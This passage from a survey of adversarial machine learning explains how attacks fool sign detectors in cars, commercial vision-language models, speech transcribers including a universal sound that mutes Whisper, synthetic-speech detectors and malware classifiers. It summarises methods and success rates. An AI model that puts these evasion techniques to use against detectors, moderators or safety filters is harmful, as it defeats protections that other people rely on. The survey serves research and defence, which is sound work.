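hiding: fᵐ  appearing: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

If an attack works in half of the video frames (f = 50%) and has five chances, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time because it must work all five times, while appearing succeeds 96.9% of the time because it needs to work only once. The average success rate over frames is 50% for both, so it doesn't reliably predict what the car will display.

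The rooftop test may underestimate how well hiding attacks work at road speeds, because the car moved slowly. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with about 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car gets one chance per second to detect the sign, and the attack has a 90% chance of succeeding each time, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach 10% of the time at 5 mph and 66% of the time at 30 mph.

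Wang and colleagues also applied a version of these formulas to new outdoor measurements of printed stop signs, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph. With full access to the detector, RP2 succeeded on average in 56.8% of frames but only 6.6% of approaches, and SIB in 87.1% of frames but 45.1% of approaches. When they used SIB to create a false stop sign, its estimated success rate was 87.6%, or 64.2% when the attack was transferred to other detectors.

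These estimates treat each chance as independent, but the car sees the same sign in the same light each time, so failures are probably correlated and hiding a sign may be easier than the formula implies. Memory also can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that didn't store signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car fooled by any attack did store them.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

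A car can still stop at a sign that its detector misses in some frames. In an earlier study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs outdoors, measured how often detectors found them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated self-driving car with software for object tracking, planning and control. None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, even though the most successful one made the detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time.

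That figure overstates the attack's effect because it averages over distances of up to 45 metres, and this detector couldn't find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. By the same average, the detector missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

The other attacks mostly failed at the distances where the car has to decide whether to brake. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, and at 15 to 20 metres one detector still found the sign altered with SIB in 90.4% of frames. The researchers then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on those distances, which raised the violation rate by around 70% (presumably percentage points, since the rate had been zero). An attack may therefore fail against the whole system only because its designers optimised it for the wrong goal.

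Later tests on vehicles also support the prediction that creating a false sign is easier than hiding a real one. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or logos but that detectors classify as signs. They drove two commercial cars past these pictures, ten times for each scenario. A 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of all runs.

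Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about the pictures that imitated stop signs. Only 21% said they saw a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But just 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, so it might still attract attention. In a simulator, a self-driving car stopped for the picture in all ten runs. On the real cars, the researchers recorded only what the display showed, which doesn't establish that either car would have braked.

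More recent attacks target models that turn camera images directly into a driving plan. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printable patches on recorded drives. For one planner, the share of plans that brought the car dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%, while the rates of leaving the road and driving the wrong way stayed at zero. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a car in front displays a series of patches that steer the car behind it towards a destination the attacker chose. The attack worked in a simulator and on DonkeyCar, a small model-car platform. Neither paper tested a production car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for tests on real hardware in which the car's response changes what its camera sees next, because an attack that often fools a detector can fail against the full system.

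### Commercial vision-language models

An attacker can upload image files directly to an online service, without using a printer or camera. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language. They had no access to the models' weights, so they used public versions of CLIP as surrogates.

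CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and things with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The attacker picks a target, such as a photograph of another person, and looks for the x′ that maximises

Σ over the CLIP models f of cos( f(x′), f(target) ), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues did this with 15,000 steps of ordinary projected gradient descent, making random changes to the image along the way to help the perturbation transfer. They took photographs of ten public figures and perturbed each one towards each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. They then asked four models who was in each picture. (They left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, which refused to identify people.)

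| Model | Didn't name the true person | Named the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

The last column is the stronger evidence, because a model can fail to name someone for many reasons but is very unlikely to identify Jackie Chan as "Shakira" by accident. Zhang and colleagues also perturbed eight photographs of well-documented historical events towards the words "fake news". When asked whether the events were real, the six models tested called them fake in 37.5% to 100% of answers. Perturbed images also got past content filters that had rejected the originals.

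The results depend heavily on the perturbation budget, and at 4/255 the models almost never named the attacker's chosen person. Zhang and colleagues concede that an attentive viewer may notice the perturbation at 8/255, which fits the earlier finding that people who look for changes of this size usually see them.

Images with a lot of text are harder to attack, probably because the models recognize text well. When the researchers perturbed only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. When they perturbed the whole screenshot, including the words, it worked on some models. For pictures of medicine boxes, they had to raise the perturbation limit to 32/255.

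Zhang and colleagues chose their source and target images by hand. They argue that their success rates are still lower bounds, because a real attacker could also try several images in private and publish only one that works. A determined attacker could do this, but that doesn't make the rates a good estimate for an arbitrary picture. Hand-picking is less of a concern for the identity test than for the single examples, because the test includes every pairing of the ten people. Newer models have since replaced many of those in the study, and the newer models' error rates could be higher or lower.

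### What would a wrong answer lead to?

The attack on vision-language models has several advantages over the attack on road signs. The model receives the file almost exactly as the attacker made it, one wrong answer may be enough, and that answer goes straight to a person. A car's camera captures many views of a sign, and the driver can see it too. A driver who notices a stop sign will normally stop even if the dashboard doesn't show one. Covering the sign would hide it from both the driver and the camera. Without a driver, more depends on the car's other sources of information. Lidar, which measures distances with a laser, can help confirm an obstacle ahead but can't read a printed speed limit. A stored map can include the limit.

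People are less likely to catch a model's mistake when they ask about something they can't judge themselves. Someone who recognises Taylor Swift won't believe an answer that names Elon Musk. But Zhang and colleagues also altered a photograph of a death cap, a deadly mushroom, so that models would identify it as an edible oyster mushroom. Grok said it was safe to eat, and someone who needs to ask may not know otherwise. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether people believed the models' answers.

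A long answer can expose the attack. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed a picture of the painkiller Tylenol towards Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes birth defects, Grok's explanation mentioned Roaccutane. When they asked for a single sentence, the answer no longer mentioned it.

A second check helps only if the perturbation doesn't also affect it. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for a perturbed photograph of Donald Trump, so a model that used it to verify the picture would have found support for the wrong name. But when asked what one of the perturbed news articles said about the person in it, the model read the headline, found the full article online and identified the right person.

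## What changes when the input is sound?

A camera records a whole stop sign at once, but a microphone records a spoken sentence over several seconds. A speech recogniser, or transcriber, has to produce a sequence of words, while an image classifier only has to choose one label. An attacker who wants a particular sentence has to make the recogniser output every word correctly. Speaker verifiers, which check whose voice it is, and detectors of synthetic speech return a single decision, so attacking them is more like attacking an image classifier.

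### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of measurements of a sound wave. Speech recordings often have 16,000 of these samples a second, each a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767, so a five-second clip is a list of 80,000 numbers. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, describe how a typical transcriber processes them:

1. It filters the recording and cuts it into short overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long.
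2. A Fourier transform computes how strong each frequency is in each frame, which gives the frame's spectrum.
3. Fixed formulas rescale the spectrum to imitate human hearing and keep the parts that matter most for speech.
4. A neural network turns these features into probabilities for letters or speech sounds.
5. A decoder searches for the most likely text.

People speak at different speeds, so the transcriber doesn't know in advance which frames belong to which letter. DeepSpeech, a transcriber with an open-source version by Mozilla, gives every frame a probability for each letter, for a space and for a blank. The decoder merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. Suppose a clip has three frames with these probabilities:

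| Frame | n | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five sequences reduce to "no": n-n-o, n-o-o, n-o-blank, n-blank-o and blank-n-o. Their probabilities add up to 0.531, while the five sequences for "on" add up to only 0.028. The loss for a phrase is the negative logarithm of its total:

loss = −ln Σ over sequences π of P(π₁) · P(π₂) · … · P(πₙ).

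The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability that a transcriber gives a text, counting every way to align its letters with the audio frames. For one recording, the loss is 0.63 for "no" and 3.58 for "on". An attacker who wants the transcriber to write "on" changes the audio samples to lower the loss for "on", and doesn't have to choose a frame for each letter.

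### Making DeepSpeech write a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this loss to attack DeepSpeech with full access to its weights. They measured the perturbation in decibels (dB), relative to the loudest sample in the original recording:

20 · log₁₀( max |δ| / max |x| ).

Decibels measure the perturbation's peak, or L∞ norm, relative to the peak of the speech on a logarithmic scale. In speech that peaks at 10,000, a perturbation that peaks at 100 is at −40 dB, and one that peaks at 1,000 is at −20 dB. The attacker searches for a perturbation within a loudness limit that makes the model output the chosen phrase, then lowers the limit and repeats the search until it fails.

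Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong phrases at random for each. DeepSpeech had to write the phrase exactly, without a single misspelling, and the attack succeeded every time. The average perturbation was −31 dB, or a peak of about 280 in speech that peaks at 10,000. They also tried other goals:

| Goal | Average perturbation |
|---|---|
| A chosen phrase, starting from speech | −31 dB |
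| The same, with a loss that ignores letters already correct | −38 dB |
| A chosen phrase, starting from classical music | −20 dB |
| 50 characters a second, the most DeepSpeech can write | −18 dB |
| An empty transcript, starting from speech | below −45 dB |

The perturbations in the second row reliably fool only a decoder that takes the most likely symbol in each frame. A decoder that compares many sequences often produced something close to the phrase but not identical.

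FGSM's single step couldn't make a transcriber produce chosen phrases. The loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and Carlini and Wagner concluded that the near-linear behaviour seen with images doesn't hold for audio. But FGSM could still cause untargeted errors, so it probably failed partly because producing a chosen phrase is harder. Untargeted errors are rarely much use to an attacker, since they may only be misspellings such as "sentense".

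Adding a little random noise to a perturbed recording removed the attacker's phrase. To withstand noise at −30 dB, the attack needed about 10 dB more distortion, or roughly three times the amplitude. None of the perturbations worked when a loudspeaker played the recording and a microphone picked it up.

### Hiding the change under louder sounds

Carlini and Wagner described their perturbations as nearly inaudible. But in a listening test reported in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), 66% of answers about recordings made with the same method reported background noise, compared with 19% for unaltered recordings. As with images, limiting the largest change to any one sample does not account for where the changes fall, and a faint hiss is much easier to hear in a pause than during a loud vowel.

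A loud tone makes people less sensitive to quieter tones at nearby frequencies. Psychoacoustics, the study of how people perceive sound, calls this masking. A tone at 1,000 hertz can hide a faint one at 1,100 hertz but leave an equally faint one at 5,000 hertz audible. MP3 compression saves space by calculating which details listeners wouldn't hear and discarding them. An attacker can use the same calculation to find where to add sound that listeners wouldn't notice.

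Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to attack Kaldi, a widely used open-source transcriber. Their attack scales down the gradient wherever the perturbation comes close to the threshold. They measured the word error rate, which here is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the attacker's sentence. The thresholds make the attack harder, and adding them raised the error rate from 1.43% to 64.29%. Choosing the best moment in the recording for each sound of the hidden sentence lowered it to 36.43%.

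With more computation, the attack produced the exact sentence in up to 98 of 100 recordings when the perturbation could exceed the calculated thresholds by up to 40 dB, and in at least 91 when it could not exceed them at all. In a soundproof room, 22 people transcribed the original and altered speech with word error rates of 12.59% and 12.61%, and none of them made out the hidden sentences. When other listeners could compare the versions directly, they usually rated the originals higher.

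Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a transcriber based entirely on neural networks, and added a penalty to the loss:

average over frequencies k of max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 ),

where p is the loudness of the perturbation in decibels and θ is the masking threshold of the original recording. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, a perturbation at 35 dB costs nothing and one at 46 dB adds 6 to the sum. The attack first finds a fairly small perturbation that works, then removes the limit on its size and pushes it under the thresholds.

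After the attack, Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 recordings exactly as the sentences the attacker had chosen. Before the attack, it transcribed only 58.6% of the same recordings perfectly. The table gives the answers of the 77 listeners whose results counted.

| Listeners' answer | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's method | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
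| Judged it identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The difference between 19% and 23% could be chance. When listeners compared the original with the masked version and had to pick the more natural one, they chose the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So someone who hears only one recording probably won't notice the change, but comparing the two can reveal it.

### What a room does to the perturbation

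In a room, a microphone picks up a loudspeaker's sound, followed by weaker copies reflected off the walls. Suppose two neighbouring samples of a perturbation are 3 and −3, and an echo arrives one sample later at half the strength. The microphone records 3, −1.5 and −1.5 instead of 3 and −3. At 16,000 samples a second, sound travels only about 2 centimetres between samples, so moving the microphone slightly changes which samples overlap.

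Qin and colleagues simulated 100 rooms of different sizes, with the loudspeaker and microphone in different places. Carlini and Wagner's method and Qin's own masked attack both had a 0% success rate. The team then optimised over random echoes, as Athalye and colleagues had done with camera angles, and the success rate rose above 60%. Adding masking to this version lowered the rate to about 50%, and listeners still reported noise in 83% of those recordings, because a perturbation large enough to survive the echoes was too large for masking to hide.

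These rooms were simulated, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their attack didn't fully work over the air. Other attacks have worked through real loudspeakers, but with limitations. Yakura and Sakuma's attack succeeded with phrases of two or three words, and in one case the perturbation was louder than the original recording. CommanderSong hides commands in music but has to be adjusted to the loudspeaker and recording device.

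### Commands that sound like noise, and ultrasound

An attacker doesn't have to hide the sound if people don't recognise it as speech. *Hidden Voice Commands*, a 2016 paper by Carlini and colleagues, started from the features the transcriber would compute for a command and worked backwards to a new sound with those features. Most of these sounds were unintelligible to people, although Schönherr and colleagues point out that an attentive listener might find the noise suspicious.

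Some attacks on speech transcribers exploit a difference between human hearing and the fixed formulas a transcriber first applies to a recording. Those formulas discard some of what people need to understand speech, so an attacker can make a recording hard for people to understand with little change to the features the formulas produce. Many transcribers use similar formulas, and Abdullah and colleagues report that attacks on this stage work across systems and can take as few as ten queries.

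Ultrasound attacks instead exploit the microphone. People can't hear frequencies above about 20,000 hertz, but a microphone's electronics distort strong ultrasound and create new, lower frequencies. Two tones at 25,000 and 26,000 hertz, for example, can produce one at 1,000 hertz. DolphinAttack used this effect in 2017 to give Alexa, Siri and Google Home commands that people couldn't hear. According to Schönherr and colleagues, the attacker has to tailor the signal to a specific microphone. The recording contains the command, so the transcriber's output is correct. A more robust network therefore wouldn't help, and the fix has to start with the hardware.

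### Do perturbations transfer between transcribers?

The makers of commercial voice assistants don't publish their models, so transfer matters as much for sound as for images. Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in their random starting weights. They then used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make 17,243 recordings that one copy transcribed as a chosen phrase, such as "open the door". No other copy transcribed any of the recordings as the chosen phrase or had that phrase among its ten most likely transcriptions.

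The recordings also failed on a copy of the model trained from the same starting weights. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to tiny random differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations, which can add up during training. About 240,000 recordings made with PGD failed as well. Perturbations transferred only when the target was already one of the model's most likely transcriptions. For example, "Mary belittled a lamb" might be the second most likely transcription of "Mary had a little lamb". Quiet perturbations towards the second most likely transcription transferred 6.5% of the time, and louder ones 40% of the time.

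This test was much stricter than most image tests, where any wrong label counts as success. Plain PGD also transfers badly between image classifiers, though later attacks improved on it. The result shows that two standard attacks don't transfer whole sentences, but it doesn't settle what an attack designed for transfer could do.

Abdullah and colleagues suspected an exception for transcribers built from the same pretrained model. CommanderSong's recordings, made to fool Kaldi, also fooled a commercial transcriber from iFlytek, possibly because iFlytek had fine-tuned the same pretrained model (trained it further on its own data). *TransferBreaker* (2026) supports this explanation. Perturbations made on a public model worked on private fine-tuned versions almost as well as on the original. Many companies build their transcribers by fine-tuning a public model, so this exception may cover a large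 share of the systems in use.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer between unrelated models. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found that attacks built on transcribers trained with CTC loss didn't transfer to Whisper-small, one of OpenAI's Whisper transcribers. It suggests that this is partly because Whisper computes different features from the sound and writes pieces of words instead of single letters. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) succeeded in transferring attacks from Whisper to CTC transcribers. Its attack changes features that a speech model has learned, then rebuilds the voice with a vocoder, a program that turns features into sound. Recordings made against Whisper-small also caused errors in larger and smaller Whisper models and in two CTC transcribers, where most older attacks had little effect. However, the paper measured word errors, so it doesn't show that an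 attacker could make another model transcribe a chosen sentence.

### Muting Whisper

Whisper writes its text piece by piece and stops when it outputs a marker for the end of the text. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *Muting Whisper* that an attacker can stop it from transcribing anything by making this marker its first output. This is much easier than making it output a whole sentence the attacker has chosen, because the attack has to change only one prediction.

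Raina and colleagues used Whisper's gradients to compute a 0.64-second sound, limited to 2% of the maximum amplitude, that makes the end-of-text marker as likely as possible across many training recordings. The sound is a universal perturbation that plays before the speech instead of on top of it, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the speaker will say. They expect it to sound like static.

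Researchers computed one sound for each of eight Whisper models. Each sound produced an empty transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of new recordings from the same collection, and the average transcript length fell from almost 18 words to less than one. On three other collections, including television broadcasts and talks, the rates were between 92.4% and 100%. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on longer recordings, and when it failed, it usually still removed part of the text.

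The attack was much less effective when Whisper was translating. The sound computed for the medium-sized model muted 97.8% of English transcriptions but only 10.5% of translations from French. Shen (2025) later confirmed in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* that muting attacks are robust and looked for ways to make them harder to hear.

These results are consistent with those of Abdullah and colleagues, because Raina and colleagues had the weights of every model they attacked and think a sound is unlikely to mute a model it wasn't trained on. But OpenAI has published Whisper's weights, so anyone who runs it unmodified gives attackers white-box access. Someone could use the sound to get hate speech past an automatic moderator, or to keep a private conversation out of a surveillance system's transcripts.

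Audio-language models, which answer questions about sound or follow spoken instructions, can have the same problem because they often reuse an existing speech encoder, the part that turns sound into features. Qwen2-Audio, for example, uses the encoder from Whisper-large-v3. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a universal perturbation computed against that encoder alone and intended to make the whole model behave as the attacker chooses. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports attacks that change only the sound given to models that combine sound, video and text. Its best attack, which also targeted the encoder, succeeded up to 96% of the time but transferred poorly to models with a different architecture or encoder.

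### Fooling voice checks and detectors of synthetic speech

A speaker verifier turns a recording into an embedding, or voiceprint, and accepts the speaker if that embedding is similar enough to the one on file. An attacker can perturb a recording to raise the similarity, or clone the victim's voice. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a verifier that wrongly accepted only 0.01% of genuine recordings from other people. The verifier accepted a high proportion of the clones that three voice-cloning systems made from 10 to 30 minutes of the victim's speech. Cloned speech isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense, because a person might also take it for the real speaker. But the result shows that a very low error rate on ordinary voices is weak evidence that a verifier will withstand an attack.

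A bank or a phone company could add a detector of synthetic speech, which attackers would then have to fool as well. Researchers often rate these detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of synthetic recordings the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. At an equal error rate of 5%, the detector gets 50 out of 1,000 recordings of each kind wrong.

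Synthetic speech usually passes through a vocoder, which leaves traces that detectors can learn to recognise. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), which presents an impersonation attack on speaker verifiers, found that modifying the vocoder can strongly affect whether a detector catches the synthetic speech. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) trains the vocoder against a detector, so that all the vocoder's output is harder to detect and recordings don't need to be perturbed one by one.

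Before this training, all three detectors in the study reliably told real speech from synthetic. Afterwards, in the case with published rates, the detector caught only 7.3% of synthetic recordings and wrongly flagged 5.4% of real ones. Averaged over the two kinds, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. A stricter threshold would catch more synthetic speech but also flag more real speech. Training against the detector also made the synthetic speech more similar to real recordings, by a standard measure.

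An attacker who wants to get synthetic audio past a detector has to do it without ruining the recording. *MixedTruth* (2026), which studies recordings that mix real and synthetic speech and background sound, counts an evasion as valid only if it preserves the words, the speaker's identity and the sound quality. If 90 of 100 attacks fool a detector but 30 of those garble the words, the valid evasion rate is at most 60%. An attack also fails if it only makes the detector confuse a synthetic voice with a synthetic background, because the recording still triggers an alert.

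### Defences for audio

Compressing a recording before transcribing it is an easy way to disturb a perturbation. When Schönherr and colleagues applied MP3 compression to their altered recordings, Kaldi no longer transcribed the hidden sentence, but it didn't recover the original one either. An attacker who expects the compression can prepare for it. Carlini and Wagner made perturbations that survived MP3 compression, but these needed about 15 dB more distortion, or between five and six times the amplitude, which makes them easier to hear.

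Abdullah and colleagues doubted that adversarial training would protect transcribers. They argued that it could make transcribers less accurate on ordinary speech, and that it can't help against noise-like commands if the early stages give those commands almost the same features as real speech. Later results suggest that it helps somewhat against perturbations. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, most older attacks transferred especially poorly to models with adversarial training or with filters that clean the sound first. *TransferBreaker* proposes fine-tuning a public model so that perturbations computed on the original don't work on the new version.

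Comparing the output of several different transcribers should expose an attack that mutes only one of them. Raina and colleagues suggest this but note that each added model requires more computation, and that an attacker can compute a single sound that mutes several Whisper models.

When an attack is played through the air, a device can check whether the sound comes from a person or a loudspeaker. Abdullah and colleagues found that several of these checks work only at very short distances or have no published range, and that an attacker who knows about the check can often get around it. They considered one detector promising because it worked from farther away and withstood an adaptive attack. These checks don't protect a service that accepts uploaded files, because the attacker doesn't need a loudspeaker.

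## What changes when the input is a program that must still run?

An attacker can slightly change every sample of a recording and it will still play, but one wrong byte can stop a program from running, because its bytes include instructions and addresses. The attacker can still add a megabyte of useless data, because people don't have to overlook the change as long as the program runs.

### What the classifier sees

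Most of this research concerns Windows programs, which use a format called Portable Executable. Each file starts with headers that Windows uses to load the program, followed by a table of sections and the sections themselves, which hold the code, text, images and other data.

A static classifier labels a file without running it. MalConv, a neural network from 2017, reads the file's raw bytes, up to the first 2 megabytes. Byte values are codes rather than quantities, so 65 isn't meaningfully closer to 66 than to 200. MalConv therefore learns eight numbers to represent each byte value, detects patterns in the resulting sequence, and outputs the probability that the file is malware.

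Other classifiers work from properties that people have chosen. *EMBER* (2018) is a public dataset of such properties from 1.1 million files. Its second version describes each file with 2,381 numbers that capture properties such as how often each byte value occurs, how random each section looks, and which functions the program imports from Windows. EMBER comes with a classifier made of decision trees, which outperformed MalConv even without tuning. A tree's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow.

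A behavioural classifier runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records what the program does. But running every file takes time, and some malware detects the sandbox and delays its malicious behaviour. A static classifier can block a file before it runs, so antivirus products often use one as a first check.

### From a feature change to a working program

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains how attacks on programs differ from attacks on images. An attack on an image x finds a change δ that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ, which is itself an image. For a program z, x is instead the features φ(z) that the classifier computes, so the attacker needs a new program z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ. Such a program may not exist, and if it does, the attacker can't find it by inverting φ, since a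 count of byte values, for example, doesn't record the order of the bytes.

The attacker therefore has to search over changes to the program itself. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on this search. First, the attacker is limited to the available transformations, which might allow adding code but not removing it. Second, the program must still do what it did before. No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so in practice this means passing a set of tests. Third, an analyst who inspects the program should find nothing odd. Fourth, the change must survive preprocessing, such as the removal of code the program never uses.

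Meeting these constraints usually changes other features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η. For a sequence of transformations T, the attacker minimises

f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η),

where f is positive while the classifier still gives the right answer. Projected gradient descent has a similar step, which pulls a pixel back inside the budget, but there the attacker can calculate the result in advance. With a program, the attacker often has to make the change and compute the features again.

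Suppose a detector scores a program by adding up points for its features, and labels anything above zero as malware. A program that steals data scores 3, and three changes to its features would lower that score.

| Change to the features | Effect on the score | What it takes in a real program |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "uses the network" | −5 | Impossible, because the malware sends the stolen data over the network |
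| Add "opens a print dialog" | −4 | Code that prepares a document, which adds 2 points |
| Add "has a help page" | −1.5 | Nothing else |

In feature space, the best change is to remove network access, which lowers the score to −2, but the program could then no longer steal data. Adding only the print dialog would lower the score to −1, but preprocessing can easily remove a call with nothing to print. The attacker therefore has to add the document code as well, which brings the score to 1. The detector still classifies the program as malware, so the attacker also adds the help page, which lowers the score to −0.5. This attack changes three features instead of one and leaves the program closer to the boundary than removing network access would.

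The feature-space calculation is still useful as a first check. If the print dialog and the help page took off only 1 point each, no combination of additions could get the score below 1, and the attacker would know not to look for a program. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack on the features is necessary for a successful attack on the program. It is also sufficient if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly. Attackers can do this with pixels but rarely with software.

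### Changing bytes that the program never uses

In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by adding bytes only at the end of the file, where they can't affect how the program runs. They attacked their own version of MalConv using its gradient. MalConv turns each byte into eight numbers with a lookup table, which has no gradient, so they computed the gradient for the eight numbers instead. They then chose the byte value whose numbers lay closest to the direction given by that gradient.

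Before the attack, the network caught 84.7% of malware on average. With 10,000 added bytes, less than 1% of the network's input, 60% of 200 malware files evaded detection, though the network may have missed some of these even without the attack. Adding random bytes hardly helped. The gradient was much larger near the start of the file than at the end, so Kolosnjaji and colleagues expected that changing the first bytes would work better.

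Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, looked into why the start of the file matters so much. They used integrated gradients, an attribution method that compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′, here an empty file. The contribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

which is the distance the feature has moved from the baseline times its average gradient along the way. Suppose a score rises in step with a feature until the feature reaches 1, then stays flat. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero and the feature looks irrelevant. But the gradient was 1 for half of the path from 0 to 2, so its average is ½ and the contribution is 1, the full rise in the score.

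MalConv relied more on the file's headers than on the sections that usually contain the malicious code. It gave weight to a header left over from DOS, the system that preceded Windows, although Windows reads almost none of it. Demetrio and colleagues altered 58 bytes of this header in each of 60 malware files, again following the gradient, and 52 of the files evaded MalConv.

The attack takes little effort and the program still runs, but it fails the preprocessing constraint because, as Demetrio and colleagues point out, an analyst can replace the altered header with a standard one. The result is more useful as evidence about the classifier, which had learned a pattern that separated the two kinds of file in its training data but has nothing to do with what malware does. The survey *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) notes that many kinds of attack have had great success against MalConv, but describes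 hand-designed features like EMBER's as the state of the art in more traditional detection. Classifiers that use such features are a harder test for an attack.

### Adding content from harmless programs

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, tested both kinds of classifier with an attack that needs only queries. It adds pieces of harmless programs to the malware, as data that never runs, and looks for the amounts s that minimise

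f(x ⊕ s) + λ · C(s),

where f is the malware score of the altered file, C is the number of bytes added, and λ is the price the attacker puts on size. The search keeps the best of a set of candidates, mixes them, makes a few random changes and tries again. Because the added data can't affect how the program runs, the attacker doesn't have to test each version in a sandbox.

The table shows detection rates when the attack added new sections to 500 malware files, using about 500 queries per file. The rates before the attack come from the collection of 15,000 files from which the 500 were randomly drawn.

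| Classifier | Before | Size heavily penalised | Size barely penalised | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | 95% | 57% (356 KB added) | 14% (1,227 KB) | 21% (830 KB) |
| MalConv | 69% | 39% (359 KB) | 4% (935 KB) | 4% (490 KB) |

Hiding the scores hardly protected either classifier. Label-only attacks on images need many queries because they have to reduce the change until a person won't notice it. With programs, the attacker first adds a large amount of harmless content, which is usually enough to fool the classifier, and then tries to make the file smaller.

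The classifiers in this test also had low thresholds for calling a program malware, and they wrongly flagged 3.9% and 3.5% of harmless programs. A product that flags far fewer harmless files needs a higher threshold, so an attacker doesn't have to lower a program's score as much to evade it.

Demetrio and colleagues then submitted 200 malware files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus programs. On average, 46.6 programs detected each original file and 34.5 detected the version altered to fool the EMBER trees. Adding 50 KB of random bytes lowered the average to 40.8, almost half the drop that the optimised changes caused. Among nine leading products, which the paper doesn't name, the detection rate fell from 93.5% to 30.5% for the most affected and from 83.5% to 73% for the least affected.

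Packing, an older way to disguise a program, compresses or encrypts the file, which then unpacks itself when it runs. This changes nearly every static feature. When Demetrio and colleagues packed 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless programs with a common packer, both classifiers tended to score all of them as malware. Demetrio and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many packed malware files and few packed harmless ones. An attacker who packs a file may therefore make it easier to detect, and the classifier will also flag harmless programs that honest developers have packed.

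### Learning by trial which changes work

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, gave such a program a list of changes that should leave malware working, and rewarded it whenever a decision-tree classifier labeled the changed file harmless. The program could make up to ten changes per file and received only the label from the classifier. The researchers compared this method with choosing changes at random.

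| Malware | Evasion rate, learned choices | Evasion rate, random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

Each row covers at most 200 files, so even the largest gap amounts to about six files and could be due to chance. Most of the success came from the list of changes, and learning added very little. Random changes also did about as well as learned ones on VirusTotal. The median number of detections for the mixed collection fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 with learned changes and to 16 with random ones.

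Packing was the most common successful change for three of the four groups. Demetrio and colleagues found the opposite two years later, but they attacked a later version of the classifier, trained on more files, which may have included more packed malware.

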